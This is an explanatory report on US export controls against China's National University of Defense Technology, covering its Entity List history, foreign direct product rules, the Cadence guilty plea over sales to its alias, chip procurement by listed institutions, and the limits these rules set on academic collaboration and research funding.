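# US export controls on China's National University of Defense Technology

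## Why did the United States list NUDT, and what do the restrictions forbid?

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) is a Chinese military university in Changsha, Hunan province, supervised by the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. It used American processors to build the supercomputers Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 for national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The university has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List since February 2015. The list names foreign organisations and people that can receive specified goods, software and technology only under licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains it as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports of commercial items and "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses.

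### The 2015 listing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) briefly explained its reasons in *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015). It said NUDT had used "U.S.-origin multicores, boards, and (co)processors" to produce the two supercomputers, which "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". *Control Policy*, in the eCFR (the government's continuously updated online text of the rules), defines these activities broadly. They include research on a nuclear explosive device as well as design, manufacture, testing and maintenance, so simulating a warhead on a computer would seem to qualify. BIS also listed the three supercomputing centres that housed the machines.

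The nuclear half of the charge is less solid than the half about hardware. BIS stated as fact that NUDT put American processors into its computers, but it presented the nuclear use of those computers only as a belief. It did not say who held that belief, on what evidence, or which machine at which of the three sites did the work, and it published no supporting material. BIS claimed that NUDT built the computers, not that it designed weapons itself. The notice does not mention artificial intelligence.

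BIS may list an organisation when there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has been involved, is involved or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. The officials who decide must be able to state those facts, but need not do so publicly. They sit on the End-User Review Committee, which has members from the Departments of Commerce (in the chair), State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury. The committee adds a party by majority vote but removes one, or modifies an entry, only unanimously. One dissenting department can therefore block a removal in the committee, though the regulations allow a disputed case to go to another body, whose decision BIS then follows. The unanimity rule also applied to each later tightening of NUDT's entry, since these were modifications.

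Even before the listing, a general ban in the regulations prohibited exporters from sending NUDT a processor they knew would be used for nuclear explosive work. But that ban applies only when the exporter knows about the use. A distributor selling server chips to a university in Changsha could say, perhaps truthfully, that it had no idea what the finished machine would calculate. Under the Entity List, the exporter needs a licence if NUDT is the purchaser, an intermediate consignee, the final recipient or the end user, whatever the goods are for.

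The licence requirement covers "all items subject to the EAR". These include goods leaving the United States and American goods resold from a third country or passed on inside China. They also include software, technology and ordinary products that could otherwise go to China without a licence. BIS made none of the usual licence exceptions available and gave no grace period, except that shipments already aboard a carrier on 18 February 2015 could finish their journey. The listing does not restrict dealings with NUDT in which no item subject to the EAR changes hands.

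The effect of a licence requirement depends on how officials review applications. Under the 2015 notice, they were to review applications involving NUDT and the three computing centres "case-by-case". The same notice also added seven people and companies in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates, which BIS accused of supporting the Haqqani Network, a designated terrorist organisation. Applications involving those seven faced a stricter "presumption of denial", meaning that officials start from refusal.

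### How the entry grew

BIS issued the 2015 rule without advance notice or public comment, arguing that parties who knew it was coming might rush their purchases, "set up additional aliases" or "change addresses". Other names and addresses for NUDT still surfaced, and many of BIS's later changes to the entry added them.

| Date | What BIS did | Review policy for NUDT |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Listed NUDT at one address, with the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | Case-by-case |
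| June 2019 | Added one alias and four addresses | Presumption of denial |
| April 2021 | Listed the chip designer Phytium, two other chip organisations and four more supercomputing centres; left NUDT's entry alone | Presumption of denial |
| June 2022 | Added two aliases and three addresses | Presumption of denial |
| October 2022 | Attached footnote 4, which extends the controls to many foreign-made goods | Presumption of denial |

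NUDT had bought items under the alias Hunan Guofang Keji University, using four addresses missing from its Entity List entry, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019). The alias barely disguised the university, since "guofang keji" is Chinese for "defence technology", but an exporter who searched the list only for that name would have found nothing.

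The more important change in 2019 was to NUDT's review policy, which went from case-by-case to a "presumption of denial". The change appears in the table of entries at the end of the rule. In the preamble, BIS discussed that policy only for five newly listed organisations, and it gave no reason for applying it to NUDT. The purchases under another name may have been the cause. BIS may also have wanted to treat NUDT the same way as the computer maker Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which went onto the list that day under a presumption of denial. BIS described them and NUDT as the three organisations leading China's development of exascale computers, machines capable of a billion billion calculations a second.

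In April 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) added three Chinese chip designers, Tianjin Phytium Information Technology (Phytium), the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center and Sunway Microelectronics, along with national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. NUDT's own entry stayed the same, but a supercomputer builder that cannot count on American processors has reason to look for Chinese ones, and these three chip designers now needed licences for American tools and parts too. BIS said the seven organisations bought US items for activities supporting China's military actors, its military modernisation "and/or" its weapons of mass destruction programmes, wording that does not specify which organisation supported which.

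Fourteen months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities, Revision and Correction of Entries, and Removal of Entities* (2022) added three addresses and two aliases, Central South CAD Center and CSCC, to NUDT's entry. CSCC is the customer name in the US criminal case against the chip-design software company Cadence. BIS did not explain the change. One of the new addresses is on Sanyi Avenue in Changsha's Kaifu district, the same street where BIS had listed a Phytium office the year before, though BIS did not connect the two.

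Organisations can get off the list. In the June 2022 rule, BIS also removed Nanchang O-Film Tech, a Chinese company it had listed in July 2020, after the committee reviewed a removal request. NUDT would find removal harder because the regulations allow it when an organisation has stopped the activity at issue and is unlikely to resume it, and a military university that builds supercomputers would struggle to show either.

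### Footnote 4 and the chip from Taiwan

By 2022 the controls had a large gap, because many supercomputer parts that depend on American technology are made outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) concluded that conventional measures "would not effectively limit the U.S. contribution" to advanced computing at the listed organisations. In October 2022 it issued a rule that marked 28 Chinese entries, including NUDT and the three computing centres listed in 2015, with a "footnote 4". The footnote triggers a foreign direct product rule, which brings foreign-made goods under the EAR if their makers used specified US technology, software or equipment.

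Suppose a company in China uses American software to design a processor for NUDT's next supercomputer, and a foundry (a contract chip factory) in Taiwan manufactures it. The chip has no American parts and never passes through the United States. Before the rule, the EAR would ordinarily not have covered the chip, and the foundry could have shipped it to Changsha without a US licence, even with NUDT on the Entity List.

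Under the new rule, the foundry must first determine whether the chip meets the product test. A chip meets the test if it is the "direct product" of specified technology or software that is subject to the EAR. It also meets the test if the factory, or a major component of the factory, is the direct product of specified US technology or software. Because of this second condition, even a chip made by a foundry whose engineers and process are entirely Taiwanese meets the test if an essential machine on the production line derives from the specified American technology.

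The second test is whether the foundry has "knowledge" that an organisation with footnote 4 is a party to the transaction or takes part in it in certain other ways. Under the regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. It is enough that NUDT is the buyer, or that the design company carries the footnote itself, as Phytium does. If the chip meets both tests, it is subject to the EAR, and the foundry in Taiwan needs a licence from BIS, just as an exporter in California would. For NUDT, the application faces a presumption of denial.

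If an unlisted trading company places the order and no listed name appears on it, a separate control in the October 2022 rule can still apply, depending on what the goods are for. Without a licence, nobody may supply specified classes of chips, computers and components when they know that the goods are for developing, producing, operating, maintaining or repairing a supercomputer in China, or for a component that will go into one. A matching foreign direct product rule extends the ban to goods from foreign factories, so it covers the Taiwanese chip too.

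BIS defined a "supercomputer" as a computing system with a capacity of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). One petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. If each processor performed 10 trillion 64-bit calculations a second, a machine would reach the 64-bit threshold with 10,000 processors.

No licence exception applies to this control, even for spare parts. BIS gave the example of replacement chips, which an exporter can ordinarily send to China under an exception, but not for use in a supercomputer. It expected the section of the regulations containing this control to generate only five extra licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the new controls on advanced chips. The low figure suggests that BIS expected suppliers to give up the business rather than apply for licences.

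The same package contains another foreign direct product rule that applies regardless of the customer or purpose. It places a foreign-made chip above certain performance limits under the EAR if the chip meets the product test and the supplier knows it is going to China. Footnote 4 therefore adds little for very powerful chips. It matters most for less powerful chips that fall below the performance limits or are for a computer too small to count as a supercomputer, which NUDT could otherwise have ordered from abroad.

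The controls are weak where they depend on what the supplier knows. If an intermediary hides both NUDT's name and the machine the chips are for, only the performance limits can still block the sale. BIS can partly address this by telling a supplier directly that a particular customer or shipment needs a licence, but it must first find out what the intermediary is hiding.

### From nuclear simulation to military AI

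The official reasons for listing NUDT broadened along with the controls. In 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited only nuclear explosive activities. In 2019 it said it had listed NUDT over supercomputers "believed to support nuclear explosive simulation and military simulation activities", although the reasons it published in 2015 did not mention military simulation.

By October 2022, the argument for restrictions had become much broader. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that advanced chips and supercomputers were helping China's armed forces make decisions, plan and manage logistics faster and more accurately, in part through AI. It said they were also improving autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. The Bureau still cited nuclear weapons as a concern, but now also cited hypersonic missiles and the surveillance of citizens.

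This is an argument about China's armed forces and a class of hardware. In the same document, BIS repeated its 2015 finding on NUDT word for word and did not separately claim that the university was building military AI. The other organisations with footnote 4 include AI companies such as SenseTime and Megvii, as well as chip designers and universities. BIS placed NUDT under the AI-era controls largely on the basis of a seven-year-old belief about nuclear work, for which it had still published no evidence. The AI concern is not implausible for a military university with a record of building very large computers, but the public record supports it only by inference from the kind of institution NUDT is and contains no evidence that NUDT has done such work.

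The wider rationale also called for different controls. Nuclear simulation runs on a small number of very large machines, so a list of the organisations that build and host them could plausibly cover most of them. The military uses of AI that BIS described are spread across many systems and units. BIS also said that military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology and resources between its civilian and defence sectors, makes it harder for suppliers to tell which items are for restricted uses. Controls that rely on naming the military customer work poorly in those conditions, which helps explain why BIS added rules based on performance and purpose.

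### The entry today

As of 13 July 2026, NUDT's entry in the eCFR had not changed since October 2022, the date of the latest rule it cited. It had three aliases, eight addresses, footnote 4 and a presumption of denial. The three computing centres listed in 2015 have also lost their case-by-case review, presumably in October 2022, since their entries cite no other later rule. BIS has applied a stricter licensing policy, an outright "policy of denial", to the server maker Nettrix but not to NUDT.

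The rules around the entry have continued to change. The section that controls supercomputers now also covers chip-design software if the supplier knows that someone will use it to design an advanced chip for production in China. Since November 2026, BIS has also controlled the chips in any data centre worldwide that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

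In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, and of comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on certain conditions. Ordinary Chinese companies can benefit from this change, but NUDT can expect little from it because officials must still apply the review policy in a listed party's own entry.

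In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. The rule would have covered any such NUDT subsidiary without BIS having to name it. BIS suspended the rule for a year that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. The ownership test is therefore in the published regulations but not in force, and an exporter checking a customer in Changsha still has to rely mainly on the names and addresses that BIS has managed to collect.

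## Has NUDT been cut off from advanced chips and design tools?

NUDT has been only partly cut off. It lost its supply of the Intel accelerators that provided most of Tianhe-2's computing power, and replaced them with its own chip. American chip design tools still reached its campus for more than five years after it was added to the Entity List, because it bought them under another name. Whether NUDT has obtained American AI chips is much less certain, since the most detailed recent reporting concerns other Chinese institutions on the list.

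### From Intel to Chinese processors

Tianhe-2 ran on about 80,000 Intel chips. Each of its 16,000 nodes (separate computers) had two Xeon processors and three Xeon Phi accelerators, which did most of the arithmetic. The trade publication Electronics360 put its speed at more than 33 petaflops on Linpack, the standard supercomputer benchmark, and its theoretical peak at 55. The original plan was to install a newer generation of Xeon Phi, roughly double the performance and have the world's first machine above 100 petaflops in 2016, according to *China Will Deploy Exascale Prototype This Year* from TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers.

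The US government began to block that plan about six months before it listed NUDT. In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi chips for certain supercomputer projects with the Chinese company Inspur. Intel applied and the department refused, according to an Intel statement quoted by WikiChip, a reference site on processors. eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers* gives a similar account. So the February 2015 listing widened that restriction from one supplier's shipments to every supplier and every item subject to the EAR.

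NUDT's replacement for the Xeon Phi was the Matrix-2000, a 128-core accelerator. Its peak speed is 2.46 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop), compared with 1.0 for the Xeon Phi, according to TOP500's *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*. The computer scientist Jack Dongarra, who attended the forum in China where the builders presented the design in September 2017, reported that the upgrade was about 25% complete and should be fully working by November, according to HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator, Boast 94 Petaflops Peak* (2017).

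| | Tianhe-2 | Tianhe-2A (upgrade as presented in 2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 16,000 | About 17,800 |
| Main processors per node | 2 Intel Xeon | 2 Intel Xeon |
| Accelerators per node | 3 Intel Xeon Phi | 2 Matrix-2000 |
| Peak of each accelerator | 1.0 teraflops | 2.46 teraflops |
| Peak of the whole machine | 55 petaflops | About 95 petaflops |

Based on these figures, the Chinese accelerators supply about 87 of the 95 petaflops. NUDT therefore came close to the performance it had planned to get from Intel, about a year late.

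The upgraded machine still depended on Intel for its main processors. *China Arms Upgraded Tianhe-2A Hybrid Supercomputer*, published by The Next Platform, reports that the number of nodes rose by 11%. That works out to about 3,500 more Xeons. They could have been spares or stock from before the refusal, since an export ban doesn't affect chips a customer already has.

The refusal probably sped up a move to Chinese processors that NUDT had already begun. In 2013 Dongarra said that Tianhe-2's interconnect, operating system, front-end processors and software were mainly Chinese and that its builders were "only using Intel for the main compute part" (eWeek's *China's Intel-Powered Tianhe-2 Now the World's Fastest Supercomputer*). NUDT was also planning the Matrix-2000 before the ban, according to WikiChip. But TOP500 called the chip "plan B", and Intel's pricing supports that description. Intel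 had sold the chips for Tianhe-2 at a discount of nearly 70%, according to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* (2015), so NUDT had little reason to rely on an untried accelerator for its flagship. Without the ban, NUDT would probably have finished the Matrix-2000 anyway, but might not have put it into Tianhe-2.

Later Tianhe machines seem to rely more on Chinese chips. A newer system in Tianjin uses a Chinese processor called the MT3000, according to a procurement document quoted by The Next Platform. The Tianhe Xingyi in Guangzhou reportedly uses domestic chips too. Chinese media reported that it would support the training of large AI models as well as scientific computing. The Next Platform believes the Xingyi can reach exascale, roughly ten times the peak of Tianhe-2A. But Tom's Hardware's *China uses mysterious homegrown chips for new Tianhe Xingyi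 supercomputer* points out that China no longer publishes Linpack results for such machines, so outsiders cannot check how well the newer chips perform.

Processors designed in China can still depend on American technology. Phytium, a chip designer that BIS listed in 2021, has publicly confirmed that it supplies processors for the Tianhe series. According to the *Washington Post*, it also used American design tools to create chips for a military supercomputer that models hypersonic flight. BIS cited that report in a 2025 case about how such tools had reached NUDT itself.

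### The Cadence case

Cadence Design Systems, a California company, is a large supplier of electronic design automation (EDA), the software and hardware that engineers use to design and test chips. From 2002, its Chinese subsidiary's customers included Central South CAD Center (CSCC) in Changsha. The Bureau of Industry and Security found in its *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* that CSCC was an alias of NUDT and that the subsidiary had supplied it 56 times without a licence between September 2015 and September 2020, which Cadence admitted.

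| What Cadence supplied | Transactions | Value | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDA hardware, sold | 10 | $22.0 million | December 2016 to June 2020 |
| EDA software, sold | 17 | $2.6 million | December 2016 to June 2020 |
| Chip designs and related technology, sold | 7 | $10.8 million | September 2015 to June 2020 |
| EDA hardware and related software, lent | 22 | $9.9 million | April 2018 to September 2020 |
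| Total | 56 | $45.3 million | |

The total is the value of what Cadence delivered, and NUDT did not pay all of it. It includes the market value of loaned hardware and of some tools for which Cadence booked no revenue, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025). In a 2019 account review, Cadence's sales team promised strong support for the customer's "7nm project", a reference to advanced chip design.

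Cadence's sales staff in China knew that the customer they called CSCC was NUDT. On the day BIS listed NUDT, Cadence's export control officer told staff by email that sales to it would now need licences. Three months later the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use NUDT's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In October 2019 an employee had a colleague recall a weekly customer email and resend it without its mention of the People's Liberation Army in connection with CSCC. These details come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, which also describes staff concealing the true destination from the company's compliance officers.

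Some signs that CSCC was linked to NUDT could be recognized without insider knowledge. Cadence's database gave CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road, which does not exist, while 54 Deya Road is on NUDT's campus. Cadence staff addressed letters inviting CSCC engineers to training abroad to NUDT's School of Computer, and the letters stated that NUDT would pay the expenses. In May 2020 engineers supervised an installation at the university's north gate on Sanyi Avenue, the street that BIS added to NUDT's entry two years later. One technician called the site a "military based campus".

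Managers outside China had warnings too. In August 2016 Cadence's vice president for Asia-Pacific complained that the company was losing business by withholding hardware from CSCC over a late payment. He described CSCC as the "fabless maker for the China TianHe supercomputer", meaning it designed chips but had no factory. Cadence went on to sell CSCC more than $43 million of products. In January 2019 it asked CSCC for a letter of assurance, but such a letter is unreliable when it comes from a front organisation. In April 2020 a credit manager noted that there was "literally nothing about them in English" and that a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. Finance staff treated this as a credit problem, and another $15.6 million of exports followed.

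Cadence's American lawyers found the link in about September 2020, during stricter checks prompted by a change in the rules on military customers, and stopped sales to CSCC. Cadence then agreed to move CSCC's contracts to Phytium. Its due diligence confirmed that Phytium was legally separate from NUDT, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information*, the document that sets out the criminal charge. In practice the organisations overlapped heavily. CSCC's staff sometimes used Phytium email addresses, some CSCC contracts named Phytium as the party but placed the work at NUDT, and a Cadence employee called CSCC and Phytium "the same customer". A deputy general counsel at Cadence wrote that "we also know they are related with respect to all these transactions".

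Between November 2020 and February 2021, Cadence transferred software and chip designs to Phytium. It also planned to transfer the hardware but never did, and it stopped dealing with Phytium on 31 March 2021, eight days before BIS's listing of the company took effect. The transfer was illegal even though Phytium was not yet on the Entity List, because Cadence had reason to know that the items had already been exported illegally. The regulations prohibit dealing in such items, whoever receives them. BIS did not say whether Cadence recovered the hardware on NUDT's campus. In November 2020, a sales director had warned that taking back the loaned machines would be "very difficult" because the customer's projects were using all of them.

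### The plea and the penalties

In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to one count of conspiracy to violate export controls. The maximum criminal fine was twice the $45.3 million gain, and Cadence's fine was 80% of that maximum, or $72.49 million. The U.S. Department of Justice gave Cadence only partial credit for cooperation, partly because the company had not volunteered relevant communications or offered interviews with certain staff in China. Cadence also agreed to forfeit the $45.3 million gain, and BIS imposed a civil penalty of $95.31 million.

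These sums add up to $213 million, but Cadence paid about $140.6 million because each agency credited money paid to the other. The Justice Department counted $24.83 million of Cadence's payment to BIS towards the criminal fine, leaving $47.66 million. BIS suspended half of its own penalty, also $47.66 million, and agreed to treat it as paid once Cadence had paid the criminal penalty. Cadence therefore paid $47.66 million to each agency, plus the $45.3 million forfeiture.

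The deal needed a federal judge's approval, which the court presumably gave in the quarter ending 30 September 2025. The plea agreement made the fine payable at sentencing, and Cadence's annual report, *FY 2025 Form 10-K*, says the company paid the full $140.6 million that quarter. The report also refers to "our probation", which has a three-year term. The Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025), describes the agreement but does not list a sentence. Cadence must also audit its export compliance twice for BIS, with the first report due in March 2027.

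In its announcement, *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that NUDT and Phytium develop supercomputers "in support of China's military modernization and nuclear weapons programs". In the order itself, BIS kept its 2015 wording, in which the nuclear use is only "believed". The announcement contained no new evidence for the stronger claim.

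### Ordinary tools, unlisted name

Most of what NUDT bought was only lightly controlled. BIS classified the items either in categories restricted for anti-terrorism reasons or as EAR99, which covers goods that are subject to the regulations but not on the Commerce Department's control list. Cadence could generally have sold them to an ordinary Chinese chip company without a licence. These sales were violations because the buyer was NUDT, so a false name was enough to evade the control as long as nobody at Cadence acted on the clues.

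Under the rules on military customers, which BIS changed in 2020, a supplier may need a licence because the buyer or the intended use is military, even if the buyer is not on the Entity List. The rules gave Cadence a second reason to check who CSCC was, and those checks ended the sales. But a supplier still has to work out who the customer is. BIS charged all 56 transactions under the Entity List restrictions, which had applied throughout.

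On 23 May 2025, BIS told Cadence that it needed a licence to supply EDA software and technology whenever a party to the deal was in China, regardless of who the customer was. BIS withdrew the requirement on 2 July. A customer could not have avoided the requirement by using a false name, but it also applied to every legitimate Chinese customer, and Cadence reported that it hurt the company's revenue in China.

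While Cadence was selling to CSCC, an exporter could not have found that name by searching the Entity List. BIS updated NUDT's names and addresses in June 2019 but missed CSCC, and Cadence kept supplying it for another 14 months. BIS warned Cadence about CSCC in a private letter in November 2021 and published the alias in June 2022, almost two years after the sales ended. A search by street address would probably have failed too, because the 2019 update included 47 and 109 Deya Road but Cadence's records had the fictitious Beiya Road.

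BIS based its civil case on Cadence having "reason to know", which it could infer from the invitation letters, the installations on campus and the NUDT email addresses. The criminal charge set a higher standard, that Cadence had acted "knowingly and willfully", which the company also admitted. Few suppliers are likely to leave this much evidence.

### Nvidia chips and procurement records

Chinese institutions often buy AI chips from small domestic resellers. The Reuters article *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an bought two H200s in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000) from Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, a little-known local company. Like NUDT, Northwestern Polytechnical does military research, and it has been on the US Entity List since 2001.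 Approved buyers can now lawfully import some H200s into China, so the breach may have been an illegal resale inside the country rather than smuggling.

Renting was much cheaper. In January 2026 the same university's cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts, each for a server with eight H200s. Each contract cost about 441,000 yuan, roughly the price of one H200 in the October purchase. The university also rented older Nvidia chips that the United States bans from export to China, including at least 24 A100s for simulations of structures and fluid flow. Baptista reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found other Chinese universities and research institutes doing the same. The records contained little about where the chips came from or where the rented servers were.

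A procurement tender shows only that an institution wants a product. An award shows that it has chosen a supplier and a price. This is stronger evidence that it can get the product, because Chinese law requires public buyers to check that suppliers can fulfil an order before announcing a winner. Confirming delivery requires separate evidence, such as an acceptance record or research that used the hardware.

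An award notice from the supercomputing centre in Jinan, which BIS listed in 2021, illustrates the difficulty. In Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026), Alan Lu and Chih-Te Lee reported on a June 2026 award of 148,500 yuan (about $22,000) for two Nvidia products, the RTX 5090 graphics card and the DGX Spark desktop computer. Despite the headline, the notice does not show that the products were delivered. It gives the quantity only as "one batch" and does not specify whether the cards were the standard model, which needs a licence for any buyer in China, or a weaker version made for the Chinese market. The DGX Spark is openly on sale in China. Because the Entity List covers ordinary products too, the version of the card makes little legal difference for a listed centre, but it greatly affects how much computing power the centre would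 gain.

Military use is even harder to establish from these records. Northwestern Polytechnical bought its two H200s for its management school. The cybersecurity contracts were for fine-tuning AI models and for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and the simulations could be for either a missile or a civilian aircraft. The quantities are also small compared with the 48,000 accelerators in the original Tianhe-2. The records are still good evidence that the Entity List does not stop determined buyers from getting some restricted computing power.

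Neither report is about NUDT. Its purchases through CSCC show that it was willing to buy under another name, so it could presumably use similar resellers and rental companies, but this is an inference. A NUDT patent or research paper naming an Nvidia chip would be more direct evidence than a tender, especially if it reported results from running the chip. But a patent can name a chip merely as an example of what would work, and researchers who did run one might have rented it or used a partner's machine.

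## What does the listing mean for academic collaboration with NUDT?

An American scientist can write a paper with a colleague at NUDT without a licence, provided they plan to publish the results and don't exchange anything controlled. The Entity List restricts transfers of goods, software and technology, and co-authorship alone is not a transfer. But the scientist could still lose research funding over the collaboration, because the Pentagon now uses this list and others to decide which university projects it can fund.

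### What researchers can share

The export regulations control "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, make or use a product. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes technology and software from these controls if they arise from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish them. Research is fundamental if scientists ordinarily publish such results and the team has accepted no restrictions on doing so. If a sponsor can block publication of the findings or methods, the team generally loses the exclusion.

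Published information is also outside the controls. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), "published" information includes a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that a researcher sends to a foreign co-author with the intention of making it public once a journal accepts it. Some encryption software remains controlled even after publication.

These exclusions protect a project's results better than its inputs. In its *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, BIS warned that a project's input data may be subject to the regulations even when its results are not. BIS also considers any dealing with a listed organisation a "red flag" that calls for extra checks.

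### Visitors, employees and students

Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, such as in a laboratory, counts as exporting it to that person's country. Letting someone inspect an item can count as a release if it reveals the technology, and so can a conversation, as Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* explains. A similar rule applies abroad, so the kind of training Cadence staff offered NUDT engineers could need a licence even if the engineers received no equipment.

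A visitor's employer matters as well as their nationality. If a Chinese citizen works at an unlisted university, the laboratory mainly has to check whether the technology needs a licence for China, and much of it does not. NUDT employees come under the university's entry, which covers everything subject to the regulations, so even ordinary unpublished technology may need a licence.

BIS treats students differently from employees and officers because students do not owe a university the same duties. Enrolment or past employment at NUDT is a red flag, but neither puts a person under the university's licence requirement. The reasoning about students suits a civilian university better than a military one, where a graduate student may also be a serving officer, a case the guidance does not address.

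BIS said it had received nine disclosures from universities about possible deemed-export violations, most often involving electronics, telecommunications and information systems, and aerospace, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024).

### A worked example

Suppose an American university laboratory and a group at NUDT are studying how air flows over a wing and plan to publish all their findings. The American laboratory wants to send four things to the NUDT group in Changsha.

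| What they send | Licence needed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts of the joint paper | No | The authors intend to publish, and the drafts contain only their results |
| A dataset | It depends | Public data, or data from the project that the team will publish, needs no licence. An aircraft maker's confidential design data probably does |
| Unpublished, controlled source code that the laboratory already had | Yes | The code is an input to the project, so the fundamental research exclusion does not cover it |
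| A measuring instrument on loan | Yes | It is a physical item, and the exclusions cover only information and software |

Officials would review license applications for the code and the instrument under a presumption of denial. Calling the shipment a loan would not help, since BIS treated both Cadence's sales to NUDT and its hardware loans as violations.

Small changes to the facts can reverse these answers. If the laboratory wrote the code during the project and intends to release it with the paper, it can normally share the code without a licence. If a NUDT professor uses the instrument while visiting the United States, the instrument has not left the country, but the professor would need a licence to take it home. The laboratory may also need a licence before letting the professor read the controlled code.

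### Funding bans

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, keeps a separate list of foreign institutions under section 1286 of the defence act for 2019. The current version, *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, includes NUDT and the same three aliases as the Entity List. It covers 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, according to the department. The University of Southern California's *Department of Defense (DoD) 1286 List* dates the latest additions to 23 July 2026, and NUDT is not among them, so it was already on the list.

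Since October 2025, the start of fiscal year 2026, the department has been barred from funding fundamental research at American universities that involves collaborating with an institution on this list or using its equipment. The ban also covers the institution's employees. Congress continued an earlier version of the ban in the 2026 defence act, according to the Association of American Universities' *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*.

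In January 2026 the Pentagon announced stricter rules in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW-Funded Research*. Under the Department of War's (2026) guidance to its grant officials, the funding ban now covers 13 lists, including the Entity List. This changed little for NUDT, which was already on the Pentagon's own list. But an institution only on the Entity List now faces a research funding ban on top of BIS's export restrictions.

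The guidance is more lenient about past papers than about new projects. If a professor who wrote a paper with a NUDT scientist three years ago applies for a Pentagon grant, officials must require steps to reduce the risk, but they should not reject the proposal because of that paper alone. If the proposal itself includes work with NUDT, they cannot fund it. The law allows a senior official to waive its ban for an individual grant when doing so serves US national security.

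The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of civilian research, plans a similar ban. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a July 2026 NSF letter, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, would replace case-by-case approval with a full ban. Leading researchers on an NSF project could not work with a listed organisation on that project. Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* says they also could not hold a position at a listed organisation or receive research support from it during the grant. The policy uses 12 lists and follows the Pentagon's approach, so it would almost certainly cover NUDT.

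USC (2026) told its researchers that NSF expected to introduce the ban during fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. NSF has since dropped some other contested changes to its grant rules, but research groups were still pressing it to revise its security policies in early December, according to *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026).

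Congress has considered further restrictions. In September 2025 the House passed the SAFE Research Act as part of a defence bill. The act would have stopped every federal agency from funding researchers who collaborate with "hostile foreign entities", but negotiators left it out of the final law, the Association of American Universities (AAU) reported. A later bill would bar using any federal research award to collaborate with organisations on government restricted lists or people associated with them.

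### Visas and Canada's list

US visa restrictions apply separately from the Entity List. In May 2020 President Trump issued a proclamation suspending entry for certain Chinese graduate students and researchers with past or present links to organisations that support military-civil fusion. It does not name NUDT or any other university, and it exempts undergraduates. A NUDT researcher seeking a US student or exchange visa would very probably fall under it, even for work that needs no export licence. President Biden left the proclamation in force.

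Canada put NUDT on its list of Named Research Organizations, published in January 2024. Canadian federal granting agencies do not fund work that advances a sensitive technology if a researcher on the project is affiliated with a listed organisation or receives money or in-kind support from one. By contrast, the Pentagon applies its rule to any fundamental research it funds, whatever the field.

### Has collaboration fallen?

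The best-known study of Chinese military scientists abroad is Alex Joske's *Picking Flowers, Making Honey*, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute in 2018, three years after the listing. The report estimated that China's armed forces had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers to foreign universities since 2007, some of whom hid their military affiliation. It also found that joint papers between Chinese military scientists and foreign colleagues increased nearly eightfold between 2007 and 2017. The listing did not end such work across the military, but these figures cover the military as a whole and don't show what happened at NUDT.

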